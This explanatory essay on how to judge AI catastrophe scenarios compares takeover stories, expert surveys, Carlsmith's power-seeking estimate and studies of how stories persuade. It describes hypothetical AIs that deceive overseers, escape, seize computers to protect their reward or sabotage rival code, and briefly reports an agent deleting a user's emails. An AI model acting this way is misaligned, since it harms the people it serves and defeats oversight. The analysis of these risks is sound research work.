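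A member of the team replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which helps nobody, and that an added detail is worth having if it covers most of the likely cases and suggests a remedy. They guessed that catastrophes from misaligned AI were 20 times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. If the AI knows that it is deceiving people, researchers can also try to extract that knowledge. This argument supports assuming deception as a guide to research, but a reader who rejects the 20-to-1 guess has little reason to prefer the team's model as a prediction.

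In a later review, one member of the team still endorsed both the classification and the consensus model. They remained uncertain how likely deceptive alignment was in large language models, because it can arise only in a system that pursues goals persistently enough.

Official reports use coarser divisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which they don't. It adds that the field has no standard terms for these scenarios and that most attention has gone to active loss that nobody intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the scenarios range from one system to many and from accidental to intentional. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, covers Cotra's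 and Carlsmith's threat models, among others, so the older models are still in use.

### The main stories by assumption

The table sorts the main stories by the four kinds of assumption.

| Story | Technology | Goals | Competition | Social response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Sudden jump, one AI | Almost any goal that more resources would serve | Hardly matters | No time, because the AI hides |
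| *What failure looks like*, part I | Gradual, many systems | Easily measured proxies | Strong | People fix proxies until they can't keep up |
| *What failure looks like*, part II | Gradual, many systems | Influence | Strong | People stop small failures and miss the large one |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | About three years, many systems | Looking good in hindsight | Strong, especially with China | Competent repairs that eventually fail |
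| Production Web | Gradual, many firms | Production | Very strong | Regulators fall behind |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Gradual, many systems | No secret plan needed | Very strong | Voters and workers lose their leverage |
| Cotra's Alex | Fast after deployment, many copies of one model | Reward, or another goal that power serves | Strong between companies | Only the obvious precautions |
| Sable | One night, one AI | Alien to people | Hardly matters after the escape | Nobody notices in time |
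| *AI 2027*, race ending | Fast, through automated research | Unintended goals from training | Strong between companies and countries | A committee sees the evidence and carries on |
| Christiano's 2026 account | Months, many agents in one company | Reward hacking or other unintended goals | Strong, and theft undermines a pause | Confusion about who is responsible |

The two most sudden stories depend almost entirely on assumptions about the AI's abilities. The slow stories depend much more on the assumptions in the last two columns. *AI 2027* is fast, but people in it still have a clear chance to stop, so its outcome depends on a bad decision as well as strong assumptions about technology.

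### How competent are people?

Authors usually spend the least effort on the last column. Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, argues that many stories seem written to persuade sceptics that AI could defeat a fairly competent civilisation, so the AI in them has to be extraordinarily capable. Kendiukhov wants more stories in which AI is only slightly better than people and wins because people respond badly.

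In one example, such an AI works with human sympathisers on a supervirus. The work is slow, and they document some of it in public. The people who care have no power, and those in charge are busy or think the concern is overblown. In other examples, a government orders a company to switch off its safety filters, or companies reject a safety technique because it raises costs by 2 per cent.

Kendiukhov supports this with real blunders. A programming error at OpenAI once reversed the sign of a model's reward, so training pushed it towards the most sexually explicit text possible while the team slept. The director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory connected an AI agent to a real email account and had to run to a computer to stop it from deleting messages. The configuration mistake that gave Anthropic's models internet access during hacking exercises is similar. But these were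 careless mistakes, and people stopped each one once they noticed it, so they are weak evidence that institutions would ignore an AI that was openly helping to make a weapon.

One critic argued that extinction is much less likely if AI never becomes far superhuman, and that AI development depends on many things working. An incompetent world might wreck its chip factories or research laboratories before AI gets that far. The critic imagined an internet so full of scams and sabotaged code that people went back to paper and mostly stopped making chips. That would be a disaster, but it would leave survivors and halt AI progress. A low-competence story therefore has to explain why society stays competent enough to keep improving AI but not to control it. One possible reason is that companies profit directly from better AI.

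Another critic pointed out that existing scenarios already assume some incompetence, and that Kokotajlo doesn't regard the American government in *AI 2027* as competent. A third thought that much of the disagreement about how hard alignment is comes from different assumptions about competence. Optimists say some method could work, and pessimists may agree but doubt that the organisations involved will use it properly.

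More competence doesn't always help, because skill at repairs is different from willingness to stop. Clarke and Martin argued that if alignment is hard to patch, good early repairs postpone the trouble until systems are more powerful, while a clumsy response leads to worsening accidents that might prompt an international ban. The accidents could also destroy the trust and institutions that a ban would need. A story should therefore make clear which kind of competence people lack.

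### Which scenarios researchers find likely

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Seventy-five responded (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021).

| Scenario | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by one AI, as in *Superintelligence* | Between 10% and 12.5% |
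| *What failure looks like*, part I | Between 10% and 12.5% |
| *What failure looks like*, part II | Between 10% and 12.5% |
| War made worse by AI | Between 10% and 12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse of AI | Between 10% and 12.5% |
| Other scenarios | 20% |

Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians were similar. Nearly two-thirds of respondents gave at least three scenarios a chance of 10 per cent or less, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70 per cent or more. For the sudden takeover, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 per cent. Depending on the scenario, answers lay on average 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean. That figure would have been about 28 if respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario. Respondents' median confidence was also low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

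Most respondents, 69 per cent, had lowered their estimate for the sudden takeover since they entered the field. They may only have come to expect something else to happen first. The scenarios overlap. Clarke and colleagues also chose respondents mainly from organisations that already worked on these risks. The survey came before Critch's and Christiano's 2021 stories and long before the incidents of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

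*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a newer survey, notes that the field still lacked data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. It also found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that the experts least familiar with these ideas are the least worried.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who chose the three of 24 kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent, so even the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

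## Putting a probability on a story

The experts in these surveys judged each scenario as a whole. Someone can also take a story step by step, estimate the chance of each step and multiply. This uses the conjunction rule, which for two events is

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*)

P(*B* | *A*) is the chance of *B* given that *A* has happened. It is never more than 1, so two events together are never more likely than either one alone. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance regardless of the others, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent.

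### When steps go together

The steps of a failure story usually affect each other or share a cause. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that the organisations building AI are careless, in which case every step is certain. If they are careful, each step has a 20 per cent chance. Any single step still has an 80 per cent chance overall (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2), but the chance of all ten is now 75 per cent, because carelessness makes every step happen.

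The probability of each step has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The first step has an 80 per cent chance. Once it happens, carelessness looks more likely, so the second step has a 95 per cent chance, the third 99 per cent, and the rest are nearly certain. Giving all ten steps 80 per cent ignores what the earlier steps reveal about the later ones.

One step can also make another less likely. For example, a terrible accident makes it less likely that governments will do nothing next. If ten steps each have an 80 per cent chance on their own, the probability that all ten happen could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent.

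### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Each premise below assumes the ones before it, and all of them concern the period up to 2070.

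| Premise | Estimate | Product so far | Basis or main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised tools might do the work instead |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training and testing might remove most of the problem |
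| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | People might respond to earlier warning shots |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | He hadn't thought about this one very much |

Carlsmith found premise 3 the hardest to judge. He expected a perfectly aligned system to be very difficult to build, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. A system that fakes good behaviour has to care about being put to use and has to get past people who are looking for such faking. But a company might use a system it has doubts about because the system is so profitable.

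He called the 5 per cent a lower bound, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. Someone might build the system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or release it by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The figure also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

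In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He didn't give new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about. Doubling premise 3 to 80 per cent would be enough to raise the estimate above 10 per cent. Treating the first two premises as certain would raise it to 9.9 per cent if nothing else changed. The second premise, at least, looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2021, now that companies use agents for long tasks. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written in late 2025, Carlsmith described himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than is typical at his new employer.

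He didn't want anyone to put much weight on the exact number. With low but defensible figures for every premise he got about 1 per cent, and with high ones about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also suspected that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried.

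### Does a long list push the number down?

Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each, or 1 in 64 overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

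Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in estimates like this. People don't really imagine that the earlier stages have happened, so they don't update their picture of the world. They forget there may be other ways to reach the outcome. And they prefer middling numbers, because 95 per cent sounds overconfident. But the markets' figure for Trump required about 90 per cent for one stage and 80 per cent for the other.

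Nate Soares applies this to the six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps ends up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the format. DeepMind's team makes a milder version of this point in *Threat Model Literature Review*, noting that few people are well enough calibrated to put nearly 100 per cent on any claim.

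Carlsmith had anticipated the problem. He also wrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. If the number of steps had determined the answer, the shorter version should have given a much higher probability. This is a weak check, though, because he knew the first answer and was trying to be consistent.

He also restated the argument as a list of ways things could go well, which gave a 95 per cent chance of avoiding this catastrophe. Soares objected that any one item on that list is enough for safety, so middling probabilities raise the overall chance of survival. He wanted survival to be set out as a chain too, with every condition having to hold. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare (50 per cent), a fairly easy technical problem (75 per cent) and a research community that handles it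 competently (60 per cent), which gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, and this seems right, since a competent enough community could solve an easy problem in 15 years.

Carlsmith thinks some claims do require many things to go a certain way, such as the claim that somebody will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. Multiplying small probabilities is the right way to estimate how likely that is. If several steps share a cause, he would make the cause a separate premise. In Silver's case, that premise might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

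The word "fallacy" has also made it too easy to dismiss careful estimates. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can later be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and one reader thought the reply showed that he hadn't made the mistakes. Another objected that the early steps might go well because cryonics had become large and successful, which would make nearly all the later steps more likely too, and that few people could account for this across some 30 separate estimates. Still, someone who had taken part in a forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters there used such breakdowns all the time.

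### Does a vivid list hide a weak step?

The opposite worry is that a story with many convincing steps can carry the reader past one bad one. Suppose nine steps have a 98 per cent chance each and the tenth has 10 per cent. The story has about an 8 per cent chance. A reader who goes by the general impression might notice that the steps average 89 per cent, and ten steps at 89 per cent would give the story about 31 per cent. In the Sable story, for instance, a reader may find the escape, the money and the human helpers believable and hardly notice how much depends on one night's leap in ability. (Why vivid detail has this effect is a matter for psychology.)

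Carlsmith makes the related point that an argument with only one or two premises can hide how many separate things have to be true.

Which objection applies depends on how the estimator got the numbers. One check is to split a step in two, estimate both halves and see whether the overall probability falls. If it does, the estimator is probably reacting to the length of the list, and Yudkowsky's objection applies. The second objection applies when someone has accepted a story without estimating its steps, or when splitting a step reveals a condition that nobody had considered.

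Pessimists can also misuse long lists, by multiplying probabilities as if the items were independent. Suppose two dozen things will change when AI becomes stronger than people, and developers must get all of them right. If they have a 95 per cent chance at each, this method gives them a 29 per cent chance overall. It would also have made image generators look hopeless, since they have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right. But a model that learns one of these well will tend to learn the others.

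### Where the estimates differ

Soares gave his own off-the-cuff probabilities for the six premises. In May 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, also estimated them in a project that Open Philanthropy funded.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
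| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 69% | 1% |

The superforecasters' figures for the six parts of the argument multiply to only about 0.2 per cent. Their 1 per cent is a separate estimate for the whole argument, and a group's combined answer on the whole doesn't have to equal the product of its answers on the parts. Soares got 77 per cent from the three-premise version and said his real estimate was higher.

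The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises, including the one about alignment, a higher probability than Carlsmith did. They disagreed with him about what happens after a misaligned system is in use. Carlsmith's last three figures multiply to 25 per cent, Soares's to 90 per cent and the superforecasters' to 0.5 per cent. Another argument that alignment is hard would therefore do little to settle the disagreement, and studying whether people can contain a failure once it has begun would do more. The best reason for breaking an estimate into steps is that it shows where people disagree, even if nobody trusts the final number.

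Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters', because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and they had less of a track record on questions about the distant future. Rohin Shah put his own probabilities on Carlsmith's premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures, and reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 per cent, or perhaps 4 after correcting one premise. He was more optimistic about remedies, but thought the difference from Carlsmith's 5 per cent was tiny compared with everyone's uncertainty.

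### Many routes to catastrophe

A particular story can be improbable without catastrophe being improbable, because catastrophe may come about in many other ways. Kaj Sotala thinks most discussion has followed one scenario, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics rightly object that this scenario contains many specific details. Sotala responds by listing the alternatives at each point in the scenario.

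An AI might not need to be superintelligent if it is good enough at one crucial thing, such as manipulating people, hacking or biological warfare. It might not need to escape either, because its owners could release it for profit, out of misplaced confidence in its safety, or because they are dying and have nothing to lose. It could also stay confined and only give advice that is so good that no employee dares to go against it. If it expected a more capable rival to appear soon, it might act long before it could be sure of winning, and such an attempt could kill millions of people even if it failed.

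Different combinations of these choices give very different stories. In one, a large company follows its AI adviser into increasingly questionable decisions until nobody can stop the company, while code written by the AI quietly sabotages rival projects.

Suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe and each has a 3 per cent chance. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.97 to the fifth power, or 86 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 14 per cent. Someone can accept that figure and still think each of the five stories is very unlikely.

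But the routes in real lists overlap. An AI that escapes and then builds a virus appears under both "escape" and "biological warfare". If all five stories describe the same 3 per cent of futures, their combined probability is still 3 per cent.

Routes can also depend on the same condition. Suppose all five need alignment to fail, which has a 20 per cent chance, and each then has a 15 per cent chance of happening. Each route still has a 3 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now 11 per cent:

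0.2 × (1 − 0.85⁵) ≈ 0.11

Whether the routes are independent matters more as the list grows. A hundred independent routes at 3 per cent each would make catastrophe about 95 per cent likely. If every route requires alignment to fail, and the chance of that is 20 per cent, the total cannot exceed 20 per cent, however many routes are on the list.

The multiple-stage fallacy also has an opposite, in which small overestimates for many separate routes add up to a total that is much too high. People who are reluctant to go below 1 per cent for any route will get a total of about 18 per cent from 20 independent routes. If the right figure for each was 0.1 per cent, the total should have been about 2 per cent. The safest way to add up routes is to count each possible future under only one of them, for example the route that first makes the outcome irreversible.

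Carlsmith doubts that his premises miss many routes to catastrophe. He thinks nearly any story of a power-seeking catastrophe includes a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human power, and he doesn't expect the exceptions to make up more than half the risk. One reader of his report was less sure about premise 3, because alignment might be easy but slightly expensive. Companies that paid for it might then lose out to those that didn't, much as in Critch's stories, and a catastrophe could happen without any hard technical problem.

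### A story that is almost certainly wrong

In 2021 somebody asked Paul Christiano why so few people had written concrete accounts of how AI leads to catastrophe. He guessed that this was partly because anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, and partly because writers find it demoralising when a reader with the right background spots an obvious mistake, especially if others then use it to dismiss the whole view.

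Christiano writes such stories anyway, and they can still be useful partly because many of their details aren't required steps. In his 2023 talk, he said that he could cut almost any single point from his account and some risk would remain, since each one just made the situation a little worse. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and that the risk of takeover is 20 per cent if they do and 10 per cent if they don't. The overall risk is 15 per cent. Treating AI monitoring as a required step would give 10 per cent, because it would leave out the futures in which people do the monitoring and still lose control.

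The probability worth estimating is that of all futures in which a story's mechanism leads to the same end, since the probability of the exact plot is nearly useless. The figures Christiano gave in 2026 cover a still wider set of futures, those with takeover by any route.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano says he finds it very plausible that thinking concretely about such stories will change his views about alignment. A failed attempt to write one should probably change them more than a successful one. Suppose a careful writer would manage a convincing story 95 per cent of the time if a danger were real, and 80 per cent of the time if it weren't, because clever people can make many false things sound convincing. Someone who starts with a 10 per cent probability that the danger is real should go up to about 12 per cent after reading a convincing story, or down to about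 3 per cent if the writer tries hard and fails.

### A sceptic's case

One sceptic, a computational physicist, thinks the steps an AI would need to take over the world are too hard. The AI would have to both want to do it and be able to, and most discussion is about whether it would want to. Eight billion people already have general intelligence, and none of them could conquer the planet. All complex software has flaws, and developers mainly remove the ones that affect its job. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, and his chess didn't suffer. An AI built to do research might have equally bad judgement about how to defeat humanity, and a plan with four or five extremely difficult stages, such as inventing nanoscale factories from scratch, would give it many chances to make a mistake.

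The sceptic also expects that an AI that tries to take over too early will fail and alert people, who will respond with research, regulation and better security. Rival AI systems make early attempts more likely, because an AI that waits may let a stronger system with other goals take over first.

Carlsmith has since strengthened this case by arguing that an AI weighs a takeover against the best it can get without one, and that the comparison depends on how easy the takeover is. Someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also to make one paperclip won't leave home for a month to conquer the world just to be surer of the paperclip. So if takeover is hard, fewer systems will attempt it and fewer attempts will succeed, and a sceptic who is right about the difficulty should lower both estimates.

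One critic replied that companies will deliberately train AI in many of the skills a takeover needs, including strategy, persuasion, computer security and running large organisations. It would be odd if an AI that was good at all of these in its job couldn't use them elsewhere. Another pointed out that the risk remains even if one AI is too weak to take over, because people go on to build a stronger one. The sceptic answered that defences improve too, and that each new rogue system might face a thousand equally capable safe ones.

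That reduces the dispute to whether defences improve faster than the systems they have to stop, and whether the thousand defenders are safe. If developers train the defenders in similar ways, they may all share the same flaw, and the sceptic's thousand safeguards would be closer to a single safeguard. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. People discovered the attack on Hugging Face, and newer Claude models attacked less in tests, but those models also said more often that they were being tested.

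The sceptic's case is strongest against stories like Sable, where an AI starts with only computers and has to do everything itself. It is much weaker against stories where people willingly hand over the factories and the armed forces, because the AI can then skip the hardest steps. Those stories depend instead on people making bad decisions for years, and a sceptic who wants a low total probability has to find that improbable too.

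## Judging why a story persuades

Adding a cause to a story makes it less probable but often more convincing. A story in which AI takes over during a war needs both the war and the takeover, so by the conjunction rule it can't be more likely than a takeover by any route. Yet a reader who can't picture a takeover may start to believe in one once the writer adds a war. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called it the "conjunction fallacy" when people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In experiments they published in 1983, professional forecasters also made this mistake.

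### Experiments on added detail

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts from industry, universities or research institutes. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high. A question about oil had a similar but smaller effect, as did one about floods that Tversky and Kahneman put to 245 students.

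| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Break in diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in American oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% fall: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

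(The figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.)

No forecaster saw both versions of a question. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that this rules out one innocent explanation, that people took the shorter statement to mean a break in diplomatic relations without an invasion.

One reader of an essay about the experiment suggested a better defence. If an invasion is the only likely trigger for a break and nobody thinks of it unprompted, forecasters who read about the invasion learn something, and they are right to give a higher figure than colleagues who didn't think of it. This can happen, and it is a large part of why failure stories are worth reading. But it doesn't explain why people make the same mistake with both statements in front of them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from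 a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The combination was chosen by 58 per cent. When the age belonged to a different man, and so did nothing to explain the heart attack, this fell to 29 per cent.

A motive has a similar effect. Another group of students ranked the likelihood of several conclusions the police might reach about a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. For half of the students, the list included "killed one of his employees". For the other half, it said he did so to stop the employee from talking to the police. The killing ranked higher with the motive, although he could have killed for many other reasons. Failure stories nearly always supply a motive. In Cotra's story, for example, Alex seizes computers to protect its reward. Cotra has to explain this because her argument depends on it, but the explanation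 probably also makes the seizure feel likelier than her argument alone would justify.

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. This bias favours stories about an AI with a plan, because a reader can follow Sable's plan from beginning to end but cannot picture all the ways in which a thousand companies might lose track of what their machines are doing.

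Small changes to the question made students much less likely to rate a specific case as more common than the general case that includes it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, 65 per cent of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. This fell to 31 per cent among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25 per cent among students who were asked how many men in a sample of 100 fitted each description. Readers can test a failure story in the same way by imagining 100 futures, estimating how many include an AI takeover, and then estimating how many of those follow the story.

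### Imagining too many futures

Some consultants try to cure clients' overconfidence by helping them imagine a wide range of futures. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this on political experts, as the economist Bryan Caplan recounts on Econlib (2006). The experts imagined various ways Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave all the possibilities totalled about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent. Scaling that total back to 100 would cut a 30 per cent estimate to 19.

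The exercise also raised the experts' probabilities for things that didn't happen. It misled open-minded specialists most, although Tetlock had found that open-minded experts were generally better forecasters. Dogmatic experts scoffed at the odd scenarios and were misled less.

Canada stayed together, but if it had broken up, the exercise might have looked like excellent preparation, so two cases are weak evidence that imagination usually misleads people about unprecedented events. But probabilities that total 158 per cent are a mistake whatever happened to Canada. Someone who reads ten failure stories in a week could easily make the same mistake, and can catch it by writing down a probability for every kind of future, including the uneventful ones, and checking that they add up to 100 per cent.

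Stories also persuade by absorbing people. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, called this "transportation" and described it as a mix of mental imagery, emotion and focused attention. In an experiment with 97 people, the more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story and the better they thought of its protagonists. In another, with 69 people, absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes. Green and Appel (2024) reviewed the research since then and list lower resistance to persuasion as a possible effect. They say that stories change people "at least temporarily".

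If absorbed readers miss errors, they should check the story after they finish it, preferably from a bare list of events. Scott Alexander's rewriting of *AI 2027* probably got many more people to finish a long forecast, but it may also have made them less inclined to argue with it as they read.

### What changes minds about AI risk

Researchers have mostly tested headlines, short arguments and talks, not whole failure stories. The effects are usually small.

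*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 or 7 per cent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction.

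Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In one experiment, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after reading about extinction, a result just short of significance, but a larger experiment didn't reproduce it. Participants still thought present harms much more likely than existential ones. The experiments therefore give little support to critics who say that failure stories crowd out the public's other concerns, though the critics could still be right about legislators or funders.

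AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll of about 570 Americans. They estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out humanity or substantially disempower it, read an argument, and estimated again. Most of the arguments also appear in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that people will build very capable agents, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to them. In the main round of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and the rest kept them the same.

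One of the eleven arguments, that AI might contribute substantially to music production, was a decoy, yet participants found it the third most compelling. It ranked third from last at raising their estimates, so they weren't completely fooled, but how compelling readers find an argument is evidently a poor guide to whether it is relevant to the question.

When counterarguments appeared under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. AI Impacts had not set out to test this, and the numbers are small. Still, it is probably better to read both a failure story and a critic of it before reaching a verdict.

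Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised participants' estimates more than arguments about hostile new agents. The argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader suggested this was because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5 per cent, when the median participant had started at 11 per cent. With only about 45 people per argument, the ranking could easily change if the study were repeated.

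The largest shifts came from a live event. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of the physics department then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median moved from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, which makes the change look larger, but 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

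| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew little changed their views most, and their confidence also rose most. They may have had the most to learn, or they may have been the least able to spot a weak argument; the survey doesn't show which. Only two experts changed their views at all. The audience had chosen to attend, no comparison group heard a different talk, and the speaker helped write up the results.

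The closest thing to a test of a vivid failure story comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, in which AI experts each read one of four texts, assigned at random. One was an emotionally charged near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The others were a summary of alignment worries by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, with no reliable difference between the texts. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The experts liked Russell's text best.

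Campaigners instead want to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in a story about extinction, but can easily imagine losing a job. This finding can help campaigners choose a slogan, but it isn't evidence about whether the stories are true.

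### Eight weeks of argument

Headlines and short talks might be too brief. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk and had them read, forecast and argue for eight weeks. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on this, while the 11 concerned participants, all specialists in the field, spent a median of 31.

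The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Even this small convergence was partly due to the news. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4.

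Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. Neither side expected events to settle it soon. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was about what an evaluator would find when testing AI's ability to operate on its own, and the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average.

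The sceptics and the concerned group started from different pictures of history. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as humans were for large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were very useful for forecasting. A failure story is an argument with several steps, so the two groups would probably react differently to the same story before examining its details.

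The gap nearly closed when the two groups estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things go wrong. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they aren't typical, but their answers suggest that someone who rejects a story set in 2027 may accept much the same story set in 2400.

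### Good and bad reasons to be moved

A simple test for any persuasive feature of a story is whether a false story could have it just as easily.

An unfamiliar mechanism is often a good reason to find a story persuasive. Someone who assumed that a dangerous AI would first have to break out of a laboratory may learn from Christiano that companies could willingly give it control of factories. If that step is plausible, the reader had overlooked a route to catastrophe and should raise their estimate of the risk. Another story with the same mechanism and different characters gives them no reason to raise it again.

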